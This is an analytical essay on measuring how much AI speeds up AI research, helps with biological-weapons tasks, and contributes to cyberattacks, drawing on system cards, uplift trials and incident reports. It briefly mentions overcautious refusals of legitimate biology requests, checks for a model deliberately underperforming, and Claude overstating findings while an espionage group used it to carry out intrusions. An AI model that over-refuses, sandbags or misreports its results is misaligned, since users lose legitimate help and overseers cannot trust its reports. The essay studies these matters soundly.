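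Kwa finds that his result barely changes if code substitutes for other work more or less easily than he assumed. If it substitutes poorly, the eightfold rise means AI made coding about 23 times faster and researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it. If it substitutes well, coding became about five times faster and takes up 83% of their time. The total gain is a factor of 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

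The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of their time researchers used to spend coding, which Kwa says he is very unsure of. The same formula gives 1.9 if the true share was 30% instead of 50%, and 4.3 if it was 70%.

AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.8 reduces it to 4.4-fold, and the estimated gain falls to about 2.

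People may also write code because it has become quick or fun. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to build a web page for watching their agents run, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. But AI presumably also helps with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times faster, the 2.83 figure would rise to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and Kwa thinks the true figure is probably above 2.

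Kwa's figure is well above Redwood's guess of 1.55. By his basic formula, a gain of 1.55 would mean that eight times as much code was worth only 2.4 times as much. That discount would be large but possible, since the measure counts a throwaway dashboard the same as a training program. Anthropic could narrow the gap by having engineers grade a random sample of old and new code without knowing which was which.

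The table applies Redwood's formula to the different figures.

| How many times faster staff work with AI | Progress in methods | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey, taken literally) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 (enough to double overall progress) | 2.5 | 2 |

None of the three estimates reaches a doubling of overall progress, but the fourfold figure would be enough if the threshold referred to methods alone. Kwa uses this narrower reading and calculates that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to meet it. Whether a company has crossed its threshold can therefore depend on what it means by "progress".

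He also points out that a company can stay below its threshold and still speed up a great deal, because growth from added computing power doesn't count toward the threshold. Computing power for AI is tripling every year.

### Why Anthropic credited people with the bend

Anthropic also looked for acceleration by checking whether its models were improving faster than before. It adapted an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model uses the results of about 300 AI models on hundreds of benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. Anthropic then fitted one straight line to its earlier leading models and another to its later ones. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three models marked the break between the two lines.

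A ratio based on so few models can be fragile. Suppose a company's index has been rising by 10 points a year, and its newest model arrives six months after the last one with a score 10 points higher. The index is now rising by 20 points a year, a ratio of 2. If the new score could be wrong by 4 points in either direction, the ratio could be anything from 1.2 to 2.8. Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to test it properly. Anthropic also tested whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. The system card doesn't give the result, but it reports that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and methods used.

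The bend was probably real, since all three ratios were well above 1, but its size is unclear. The bend also doesn't show what caused the improvement. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. The company calls this its most direct evidence. Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic keeps details of the advances secret, although it gave some external reviewers more information.

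Interviews are better at establishing who had an idea than how much sooner AI helped them have it. If an AI tool had saved researchers a day a week of routine coding, they might have reached their breakthrough months earlier and still truthfully said that AI played no significant part in it. The models researchers had then were weaker than Mythos Preview, so such an effect was probably modest, but the interviews can't rule it out.

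The company also argues that Mythos Preview can't have sped up its own development. If AI did cause the bend, earlier models must have caused it, and Mythos Preview's effect will only show up in later models. That is correct, but Redwood Research points out that it isn't reassuring, because if weaker models had sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

In the first weeks of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, there were several claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each one and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it became less clear who deserved the credit once Anthropic had put together the full timeline.

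This fits METR's survey, in which both people whose work METR could check had overstated their gains. But as Anthropic acknowledges, it checked only claims in the AI's favor. It would have missed any case where a researcher got an important idea from the model and later remembered it as their own. Anthropic also doesn't say how many claims it checked or how much it revised each one down. A fairer review would take a random sample of recent advances, regardless of who got the credit, and trace each one through the logs.

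### Anthropic's later assessments

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, similarly concludes that the risk from automated research is still low. Anthropic judged the model "well below" its human researchers and engineers, and described the model's ability to speed up internal research as "in line with current trends".

Comparing each new model with current trends brings back the "boiling frog" problem, because the baseline moves. Every model can be in line with the trend while the total gain over working without AI keeps growing. Readers need that total to judge how close the company is to a doubling.

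METR (2026) assessed the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research. This mainly addresses the part of the threshold about replacing researchers, and a model could double the pace of progress long before it could do every researcher's job. METR had ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which also had a chance to edit the summary. METR considers its views better represented by a longer assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information.

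### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's models were also improving quickly by the fall of 2026, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning no significant speedup across the whole process of developing a model. The report also finds that AI is automating some parts of the research, but that people remain involved.

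The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. Code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% of all changes in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed people to guide the AI repeatedly or contribute work themselves.

These figures are compatible with little overall acceleration. If coding takes up half of research time, and the 75% of the code that AI writes takes staff no time, they would save 37.5% of their time and research would be 1.6 times as fast. But staff do spend time guiding the AI, which lowers the gain. The 88% doesn't show by how much, because a change that needs two quick corrections counts the same as one that needs two days of supervision.

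Google also tracks its progress with an internal capability index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. Like Anthropic, Google did not credit AI for its model's above-trend score.

### Kavukcuoglu's claim about self-improvement

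Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, gave a different impression a month later. He attributed the lab's recent leap in capabilities and its faster releases to self-improvement, meaning AI that helps develop AI, according to Morris (2026), *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic translation of a Financial Times interview.

In the same interview, he said that nothing had changed overnight. The lab had decided what to invest in six or seven months earlier, and those investments were now producing results one by one. DeepTech, which also uses a podcast he recorded, reports that each generation of Gemini draws on at least a year of research. AI agents control part of the computing power for developing Gemini and use it to run their own experiments, but Google has not yet automated the whole cycle. Kavukcuoglu also said he had not yet seen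 AI make a leap comparable to the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

This timeline limits how much today's agents could have contributed. If the lab chose its research directions in April or May, fewer than half of its code changes heavily involved AI at the time. People probably chose most of the directions, and AI then helped carry them out faster. That help could have been very valuable, but it would not mean that Gemini is building itself.

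The two statements can both be true if they use different baselines. Suppose Google's researchers used to find ten improvements a quarter. Now that the easy ones are gone, they would find eight without AI, but they find ten with it. The lab's pace hasn't increased, as the report says, but AI accounts for a fifth of the improvements, and an executive could fairly call it a major factor.

They may also be describing different things. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, tuned for different balances of speed and depth. AI could help the lab produce such variants much faster without making its best model improve any sooner. "Significant" could also mean a modest acceleration, perhaps of 10 or 20%.

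Each statement also suited its audience. A safety report is more reassuring if AI adds little, while a new chief executive trying to show that the lab has recovered has reason to emphasize a powerful new method. The report is better evidence about the overall pace because it gives figures and describes how Google reached its finding. Kavukcuoglu's comments are useful evidence that AI now runs some experiments, but he did not estimate how much slower the lab would have been without it.

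### Straight lines and bends

Both companies use trends to decide whether AI has sped up their research. Anthropic argues that if a company's overall progress has not accelerated, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't accelerating it. This argument holds only if the baseline is the company's own past pace, but a rule about AI's own contribution requires comparing current progress with what the company would be achieving now without AI.

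The difference matters because AI research may be getting harder. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year, but without AI it would now rise by only 5 because the remaining problems are more difficult. If AI doubles the pace, the index keeps rising by 10 points a year, so the trend looks unchanged even though progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI.

Such a sharp drop in one year is unlikely, but smaller ones are plausible. Companies have kept up their pace partly by using far more computing power every year. If a company's computing power doubled in a year instead of tripling, then by Redwood's formula its methods would improve about 17% more slowly. AI that made staff 1.4 times as fast would make up the difference, and neither effect would show in the trend.

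Bends in the index are just as ambiguous. Anthropic credited one to human research, and Google credited an above-trend model to computing power and investment. Either explanation could be right, but no one could distinguish these causes from AI assistance by looking only at the index. Changing which benchmarks go into the index or releasing a model a few months early could also produce a bend.

A company can learn more from the trend in its models' progress if it also records its staff, computing power and spending on data each year. It could use these figures to project how fast its models would have improved without AI assistance, much as an evaluator projects a team's output from past records. It would still have to estimate how much harder the research had become.

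Experiments inside the company would provide better evidence. Google already gives some of its research computing power to agents and the rest to people. It could randomly assign similar research questions to agents or people, give both the same computing power and deadline, and compare how much each improved the model. It could also have some teams work without AI for a few months to measure how much AI assistance helps people. That would slow the company down in its race with other labs, and many researchers would object, as METR's developers did. But a company that spends billions of dollars on a model could afford to run a few small projects this way, and it would learn far more about how close it is to the threshold than from another survey.

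## Measuring what AI adds in tests for dangerous biological capabilities

AI companies' safety rules also cover biological and chemical weapons. For these weapons, evaluators want to know how much more a person could do with a model than with the help they already have. A model can answer many questions about dangerous biology and still add little to what people can learn from textbooks, the web or a hired scientist.

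### How the answer depends on the person and the baseline

Suppose different people attempt a difficult but harmless laboratory project. The table gives their chances of success (all figures invented).

| | Web search and textbooks | The same plus a helpful expert | The same plus last year's model | The same plus the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 20% | 5% | 6% |
| Trained scientist | 30% | 50% | 42% | 50% |
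| Organized group with its own experts | 70% | 70% | 72% | 73% |

Compared with web search, the new model triples the novice's chance of success, but the gain is only 4 percentage points. The scientist's chance rises by 20 points. The group's rises by 3, because it already employs people with most of the knowledge the model can provide, though the model may still save the group time and money.

The model helps the scientist exactly as much as a helpful expert would. Whether it is harmless depends on whether the scientist could find such an expert. Someone planning an attack might not dare to ask, and an expert who guessed the purpose might call the police.

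Compared with last year's model, the new one adds only 1 point for the novice, 8 for the scientist and 1 for the group. This comparison makes sense if attackers can still get last year's model. They can if it is an open model, which anyone can download and keep. If it runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict or withdraw it.

The public trials have mostly studied novices, who are easier to recruit than experts. But in September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Trials of novices provide little evidence about how much such scientists would gain from AI. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends piloting studies of experts now, because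 they will be much harder to design.

### Why a high score does not establish uplift

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 322 practical virology questions, and the model outscored every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored higher on three of four knowledge tests than any model SecureBio had previously tested, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

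These tests measure the model alone, so they can't show how much it helps a person. Some of the answers may be easy to find elsewhere. A person also has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. GPT-5.5 beat the experts but scored only 52%, so a novice who relied on it would often get wrong answers to such questions and might not recognize them. The person's main obstacle might also be a lack of practice, equipment or money rather than a lack of knowledge.

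A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a task is unlikely to help anyone much with it. Evaluators can therefore use such tests to decide which models need closer study.

Safeguards also affect who benefits. In conversations with SecureBio's scientists, GPT-5.5 discussed concepts but often withheld practical details. SecureBio thinks that this probably limits how much the model helps novices, but that experienced people might still use it to choose a research direction.

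### The largest laboratory trial

The research group Active Site tested whether models help novices do physical laboratory work, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

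The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks represented steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

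Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues combined all five of the trial's tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helped at all. When they divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

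The clearest gain was in growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% versus 62.5%), but excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance between the groups that randomization creates.

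The internet group's success with cells surprised Hong and colleagues, who had expected the task to be hard for beginners because people usually learn sterile technique from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Novices were more capable of this task without AI than the experts had assumed, which left less for AI to add.

The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. During the study, the AI users came to think that AI was helping them less, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

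The trial left out some of the obstacles an attacker would face. Staff supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image. Someone more skilled with AI might have gained more, although participants who used it more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

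The models were also from mid-2025 and much weaker than today's. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to average uplift for novices using those models, so it does not rule out larger effects now.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. They had to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, which took about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

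On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still get at least three of the four successes by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. For the control group, the paper reports one additional success, which would make two, but gives the total as three.

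Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for instance by suggesting how to word a prompt. This kept people moving through the experiment, but it complicated the comparison between AI and the internet. The control group sometimes got expert help too, which probably made it more successful than it would have been with the internet alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should focus on how AI helps rather than on statistical significance, because people vary so much. Close observation did reveal useful details, for example that an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and talk often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a rule about whether a model "significantly" helps people requires some estimate of how much it helps, and ten participants are too few to provide one.

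They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that most people can already do leaves little room for AI to help. But if hardly anyone can complete a task even with AI, as Active Site's trial shows, the trial can't measure the difference either. Dividing the work into steps, as both teams did, helps because participants can make measurable progress without finishing.

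### Written plans and physical work

Early uplift studies mostly relied on written work. In 2024, RAND compared attack plans that people wrote with and without a model, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o* system card described a study in which experts and novices answered questions using either the internet or a model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a planning trial that Anthropic ran on its own in 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans with a detailed rubric that covered the main steps.

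Based on this trial and several other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people dangerous help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. A trial with groups this small can detect only large effects. If individual scores typically differed from their group's average by 20 percentage points, the difference between two groups of nine would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

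Planning trials are likely to find larger effects than laboratory trials, because language models are very good at writing well-organized plans. A grader may also miss a mistake that would ruin the experiment in a laboratory. Some skills are also easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which may explain why participants in Active Site's trial found YouTube so useful.

A laboratory trial can miss some of the ways AI helps. Active Site gave its participants a goal, a stocked laboratory and a list of available materials. An attacker would have to choose a goal, find suppliers and organize the work, and AI might help more with those tasks than with handling cells. But even a very good written plan would need someone who could carry it out. GovAI says it isn't yet known whether randomized trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

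Some biology can be done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks. This comes closer to measuring uplift than a test of the model alone, because a person has to use the model's help, but it still leaves out the physical work.

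### How a low average can hide a large effect

Suppose a model makes no difference for 995 of every 1,000 novices. The other five are unusually persistent and good at checking its advice, and the model raises their chance of success from 2% to 60%. The average success rate for all 1,000 rises by only 0.3 percentage points. A trial that gave the model to 77 randomly chosen novices would have about a two-in-three chance of including no one the model helps.

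The few people who gain much more from AI than others could account for nearly all the added danger, since one successful attack could kill many people. They might also be more likely than average to attempt an attack, because persistence matters both for trying and for getting more out of AI. Hong and colleagues looked for groups of participants who gained more from AI than others and found none. But they could check only the cell-growing task, where enough people succeeded, and a trial of 153 people would usually miss a group this small.

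A small average effect doesn't always hide a dangerous exception, but evaluators can check for exceptions by recruiting people who are already skilled with AI, or scientists trained in a neighboring field, and giving them more time. They would need a control group of similar people working without AI, because an exceptionally capable person might succeed without it.

### How system cards turn evidence into a decision

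In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses two thresholds that concern different groups of people. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause a catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons.

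Anthropic asked outside experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate how much it helped. A rating of 0 meant the model provided nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it a 0. With so few experts, replacing one could noticeably change the result.

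In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. This suggests that AI can help generalists make up for much of the expertise they lack, at least in a written plan.

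Seven of the nine participants who answered said the task would have been impossible without the model. No team tried it without the model, so these answers are guesses, and programmers in METR's first trial were wrong about how AI affected their own work.

Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-1 threshold, but it treats the model as if it does because Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models that Anthropic treated the same way. It concluded that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold, mainly because the model rarely produces original ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Because of the model's advanced abilities, Anthropic still gave it broader safeguards than the CB-1 threshold requires.

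OpenAI has also acted without waiting for proof. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which triggers extra safeguards, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could provide meaningful help. In August 2026, it gave updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna the same classification.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) follows a similar sequence. Google describes how someone might cause harm, assesses the model against its capability thresholds, adds knowledge tests and outside testing, and checks whether the model might be deliberately underperforming. It then reaches a conclusion about the capability and tests the model's safeguards separately.

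None of these companies can base a decision on a large trial of each new model. The laboratory work alone in Active Site's trial took eight weeks, but OpenAI gave SecureBio only about a week with GPT-5.5. GovAI therefore suggests running trials separately from product releases, ideally every six months, to check whether the quicker tests predict what people can actually do. It also argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them.

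Even a precise estimate of uplift would not translate directly into a level of danger, because the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak also depends on how many people want to cause one and what other obstacles they face. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters were asked to imagine that a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of such an outbreak.

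### What STREAM asks developers to report

Readers can judge these decisions only if developers explain their tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for doing so, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and nonprofits. It covers six subjects:

- Threat relevance: what danger the test relates to, and which results would rule a capability in or out.
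- Test construction: how many questions there are, what they look like and how graders score them.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how it tried to get the model's best performance.
- Model performance: typical and best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline performance: how people did on the test, who they were and how their test differed from the model's.
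- Interpretation: how the results support the conclusion, what would have disproved it and whether anyone disagreed.

STREAM's items on baseline performance matter most for attribution. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the practical virology test, while experts averaged 22%. Under STREAM, a developer that reports such a comparison should describe how it recruited the experts and how it got them to do their best. SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of the questions. On another of its tests, the one expert who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered only two questions.

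Asking in advance which results would rule out a capability would also make decisions easier to check. Anthropic gives a numerical mark for "notable capability" on several tests, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded most of them. But these marks don't determine whether the model crosses a threshold, so readers can't calculate how much better it would have had to do to change Anthropic's conclusion.

Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

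STREAM applies mainly to tests of the model itself and gives only preliminary guidance on human uplift studies. It covers how clearly developers report a test, not the quality of the test. A developer could follow it perfectly while reporting a test that every model passes and that provides no information about what a person would gain from using the model.

### The cost of crediting AI with too much

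If evaluators credit a model with information that anyone can find on the web, the developer may block questions that pose little additional risk. When the model refuses to explain a standard laboratory method, for example, students and attackers can both find it in a textbook. The refusal achieves little, but researchers lose a useful assistant for work on vaccines and treatments.

Developers sometimes block too much. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because too many were false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It continued to block riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change does not show how many of the wrongly blocked requests people could easily have answered by other means.

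Lifting a needless restriction is usually easier than undoing a release that should not have happened. Anthropic could loosen its filters within weeks, but a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it. So when the evidence is unclear, there is a stronger case for caution with open models than with models that a developer can still restrict.

### Fixed and current baselines

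Underestimating what AI adds can be just as serious as overestimating it. Suppose 10% of novices complete a difficult project using web search, and a developer has promised strict safeguards for any model that raises that rate by at least 10 percentage points (figures invented).

| Model | Novices who succeed | Gain over web search | Gain over the previous best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
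| Second | 18% | 8 points | 4 points |
| Third | 22% | 12 points | 4 points |
| Fourth | 26% | 16 points | 4 points |

The third model triggers the safeguards if the baseline is fixed at web search, but no model triggers them if the baseline moves up with each release, even though novices have become more than twice as likely to succeed.

A trial with a fixed baseline also needs far fewer people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fourth model's 4-point gain over the third, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group. To detect its 16-point gain over web search, they would need about 90 in each group. With a moving baseline, a developer could run an honest trial of every model and find no significant difference each time.

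The case for a current baseline is that it shows what a restriction would achieve. If the third model is open, attackers already have it, and blocking the fourth can prevent at most the last 4 points. Strict safeguards on the fourth model might then hinder researchers a lot while protecting people only slightly. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to recreate as AI spreads into ordinary tools. Active Site had to block the AI summaries in search engines, and fewer people will be used to working without AI.

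A current baseline should include only what attackers can get. It should exclude a developer's own previous model if the developer could still restrict that model or if only vetted customers have access to it. When attackers can switch between models from two or more developers, each developer can point to the others' models and claim that its own adds almost nothing.

Anthropic compares its models both with fixed baselines and with earlier models. Its experts rate models against textbooks and web search, a baseline that stays the same from one release to the next. The weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold were also measured against a fixed baseline, human experts. Three weeks later, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic supported the same conclusion partly by noting that the new model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1.

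Even a fixed scale can miss gradual change if it is too coarse. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that experts gave that model a median rating of 2 out of 4 in April. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating five months later. The newer model may be about as useful as the older one, or it may be more useful but still not meet the description of a 3. Different experts may also have used the scale differently.

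The system card for Mythos 5.2 contains a measure that can show smaller changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the teams' 16-hour projects without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. That is a large increase in under two months, though it rests on the graders' judgment and the projects may have differed. The quoted passages also don't make clear whether "without Claude Mythos 5.2" means without any AI or with an older model, which would greatly change what the estimates mean.

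Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have changed its decision. He doubts that comparing each model with the one before it will catch a dangerous model in advance.

A developer could address much of this by publishing two numbers for every model. The gain over textbooks and web search without AI would show how far the total gain from AI has risen and whether it has reached the level at which the developer promised to act. The gain over the best model anyone can freely download would show how much restricting the new model's release could prevent. The developer would also have to keep its thresholds the same or reassess its older models whenever it changed them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the year's changes, so a model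 that falls below the threshold today may not have passed the same test as one that fell below it a year ago.

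## How attribution errors distort attack counts and risk forecasts

An uplift trial estimates how much AI changes the chance that an attempt succeeds. The harm that follows also depends on how many attempts people make:

Successful attacks = attempts × chance of success

Suppose that without AI, attackers would make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed in 2% of them, for 20 successful attacks. With AI, they make 1,500 attempts and succeed in 3%, for 45 (all figures invented). AI added 25 successful attacks. Someone who blames AI for all 45, because every attacker used it, is counting 20 that would have happened anyway. A forecast based only on the change in the chance of success would be too low, because it would give 1,000 × 3% = 30 successful attacks and miss the 15 that come from the extra attempts.

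Measuring the two changes separately and adding them up doesn't work either. The extra attempts alone would add 10 attacks, and the higher chance of success alone would add another 10, but the total increase is 25. The remaining 5 occur because the extra attempts are also more likely to succeed.

The figure of 20 successful attacks without AI is also an estimate. If attempts were already growing and would have reached 1,200 without AI, 24 would have succeeded at the same 2% rate, and AI added 21 of the 45. The success rate alone can also mislead. If AI attracts many unskilled attackers, there might be 3,000 attempts, each with a 1.5% chance of success. That would still produce 45 successful attacks, although a typical attempt would be less likely to succeed than before AI.

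Victims also don't notice every attack. If they notice half of 20 successful attacks one year and three quarters of 20 the next, the official count rises from 10 to 15 with no increase in attacks.

### A campaign in which AI did most of the work

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions, and estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes.

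The 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work that AI did. It doesn't show how many of the intrusions the group would have managed without Claude. Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, so it may already have been able to carry out any one of these intrusions. The group's earlier campaigns would be the natural baseline, but the report doesn't make that comparison.

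The share may also be too high, because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. The estimate leaves out any days that operators spent researching targets by other means. It also leaves out the work of additional teams, to which Anthropic says the group seems to have handed its access. Claude also created extra work for the operators, who had to check its results because it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't work.

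AI's most plausible contribution was to let a few operators pursue many targets at once. How many successful attacks that added depends on how well they would have done by hand. Suppose 5 of the 30 attempts succeeded. If the same operators could have attacked only 10 targets without AI, with the same one-in-six chance each, they would have expected fewer than 2 successes, so AI added more than 3. But if slower, more careful work would have succeeded half the time, they would have expected 5 successes without AI.

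The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized the report for including no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to recognize an attack. Without them, outsiders can't easily check how much the AI did. He also thought that existing defenses would probably catch the open-source tools. That is a fair objection to calling the attack new, but a group can do more damage with old tools if it can use them against more targets.

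### Attacks that are faster and cheaper but not new

A year later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a November 24 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combine software built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), NCSC officials wrote that none of the vulnerabilities or attacks were novel and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of what they had seen.

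AI may still have made a difference. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that, according to the NCSC, these tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. Low costs make more attempts worthwhile, and an exhaustive search is more likely to find a weakness the organization forgot. The agency points out that an exposed key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. If the owner would have removed the key before a slower search found it, the attack happened only because the search was faster.

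Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, as recounted by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, giving it almost no technical guidance, and the agent succeeded within 90 minutes. A skilled hacker could probably have done the same, so how much the AI helped depends on whether this attacker had those skills or could have hired someone who did. The example also comes from a talk about striking cases, which is unlikely to include failed attempts.

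The NCSC's statement is about attacks in which someone found signs of AI use. The number of these attacks can rise much faster than the total number of attacks, because attackers may use AI for attacks they would otherwise have made by hand. Suppose attackers used to make 100 attacks a month, all by hand, and now make 70 by hand and 50 with AI. AI-assisted attacks have risen from 0 to 50, but the total has risen by only 20.

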